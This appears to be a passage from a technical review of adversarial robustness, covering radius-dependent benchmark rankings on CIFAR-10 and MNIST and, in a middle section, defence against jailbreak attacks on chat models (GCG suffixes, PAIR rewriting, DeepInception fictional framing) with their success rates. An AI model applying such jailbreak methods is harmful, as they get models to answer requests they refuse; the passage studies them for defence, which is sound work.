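A network can rank highly on a benchmark because it closely fits the benchmark's radius, even if every network on the benchmark trained correctly. Of the 22 papers that Risse and colleagues surveyed, 12 used a single radius and only five examined the radius extensively. Three of those five studied a certification method that produces a range of radii anyway. Risse and colleagues' own comparison on CIFAR-10 shows that results at a single radius can be misleading. The table gives their results, with errors converted to robust accuracy in per cent.

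| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62 | 32 | 8 |
| Adversarial training with a margin penalty | 58 | 37 | 16 |
| Training on a provable bound | 57 | 43 | 27 |
| Margin penalty for several norms | 46 | 26 | 9 |
| Ordinary training | 40 | 1 | 0 |

Adversarial training is the best of the four defences at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last, by one point, at 8/255. The order doesn't reverse completely, and the networks are small and far less robust than the ones Ding and colleagues trained. But all three radii are within the range that papers on CIFAR-10 normally use, so a researcher could have honestly reported any of the three rankings.

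Testing at a few more radii makes such a surprise less likely, but only a full robustness curve can rule it out. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite sets of radii with no radius in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every radius in the first set and the other is better at every radius in the second.

On MNIST, a much smaller relative change in radius can reverse a ranking. Mądry and colleagues' network beats the binarized generative classifier of Schott and colleagues at 0.3 but does much worse at 0.35. Schott and colleagues call the network's lead an artefact of the threshold, because its training optimised it for 0.3. On CIFAR-10, accuracy curves cross more gradually because their slopes differ less.

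Current benchmarks still mostly fix the radius. RobustBench has a separate leaderboard for each combination of dataset and norm, ranking networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at one radius. For CIFAR-10, the radii are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. Pan's comparison of fast training methods, from November 2026, uses three datasets and two suites of strong attacks, but trains and tests everything at 8/255. It therefore checks whether a ranking holds under a different attack, but not at a different radius.

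This matters most when the scores are close. On CIFAR-10, the four best fast methods in Pan's comparison score between 49.89% and 50.45%. Training N-FGSM at 12/255 raises its score at 8/255 by 2.1 points but lowers its clean accuracy by 9 points. A half-point difference could therefore come from a different trade-off between small and large radii, and the main comparison omits the clean accuracy that would help a reader tell.

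The customary radius also has no special meaning across datasets. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest L∞ distance between images of different classes as 0.27 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.07 on the German traffic signs. Two signs that close can't both have a margin above 0.035, or about 9/255, so the usual CIFAR-10 radius is near the limit for the traffic signs.

### Longer attacks on language models

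In language models, robustness can extend well beyond the training setting. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to answer a harmful request it should refuse. One kind appends a suffix of seemingly meaningless tokens (words or pieces of words) that an algorithm has optimised. The suffix length limits the attacker much as a radius does.

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, trained five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests with adversarial suffixes attached. They generated the suffixes with GCG, an attack that uses gradients to decide which tokens to swap. Each training run used one suffix length between 5 and 50 tokens, and the tests used lengths from 5 to 120. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the success rate of attacks of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every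 setting. This training took about 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

They also analyse a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems from examples in its prompt. The attacker adds M altered examples to a prompt of N clean ones, each with d values. For a model trained with M_train altered examples and tested with M_test, the error is at most of the order of

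$$d + \frac{d^2}{N} + N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}.$$

The last term stays the same if M_train grows like the square root of M_test. Increasing the number of altered examples in testing from 20 to 120 multiplies the term by 36, and increasing the number in training by a factor of about 2.4 cancels that. In the experiments, the success rate of GCG rose with √M_test / M_train in all five models, with correlations above 0.7. This is better evidence for the general trend than for the exact square root, since M_test / M_train would probably also correlate with the success rate.

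In the theory, each altered example may change by at most ε, which is the same in training and testing, whereas the image experiments vary ε. Only the number of altered examples grows, which is more like giving an L0 attacker more pixels than letting an L∞ attacker change every pixel further. Tokens also have no brightness threshold that a slightly longer suffix could cross everywhere at once. The result is therefore compatible with a sharp drop on MNIST, and it shows that training with a limited attacker doesn't always produce one.

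These models also become less robust as the test suffix gets longer, just as accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls with a larger radius. A model that resists longer suffixes may still be vulnerable to other attacks. PAIR, which uses another language model to rewrite the request, succeeded 84% of the time against one model before adversarial training, 42% after training on 20-token suffixes and 55% after training on 50-token ones, so the longer suffixes gave no further protection. The success rate of DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fictional scene, fell to zero on the same model after training on 20-token suffixes.

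### Where the analogy fails

We can compare these failures by imagining training with a perfect attack, one that always finds the worst change within the permitted set.

| Failure | Where the missed adversarial examples lie | Would a perfect training attack prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Drop past the training radius | Just outside the box | No |
| Weakness in another norm | Mostly outside the box, with large changes to a few pixels | No |
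| Catastrophic overfitting | Inside the box | Yes |
| Ranking that depends on the radius | Anywhere, since the networks may be sound | No |

Catastrophic overfitting is a failure to solve the training problem. After the collapse, the true worst-case loss is high and only the single-step estimate of it is low. The MNIST drop can occur even when the training problem is solved, because brightness thresholds of 0.35 and 0.50 have the same worst-case loss at radius 0.3. Training with a stronger attack therefore fixes catastrophic overfitting but not the MNIST drop. A larger training radius helps on MNIST but makes a single-step method more likely to collapse.

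In all three training failures, two networks can have nearly the same training loss but very different robustness outside the training setting. The usual evaluation doesn't detect this difference when it uses the same radius, norm or single-step attack as training. In the benchmark case, researchers do the fitting by preferring methods that score well at the customary radius. Risse and colleagues describe how this could happen, but a ranking of methods that changes with the radius doesn't prove that it did.

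Evidence for one of these failures is only weak evidence for another. CIFAR-10 networks can collapse in single-step training and can be much weaker in L1 than in L∞, yet their accuracy falls smoothly past the training radius. A sharp drop at the radius on MNIST therefore needs an explanation other than a general tendency to fit the training setting.
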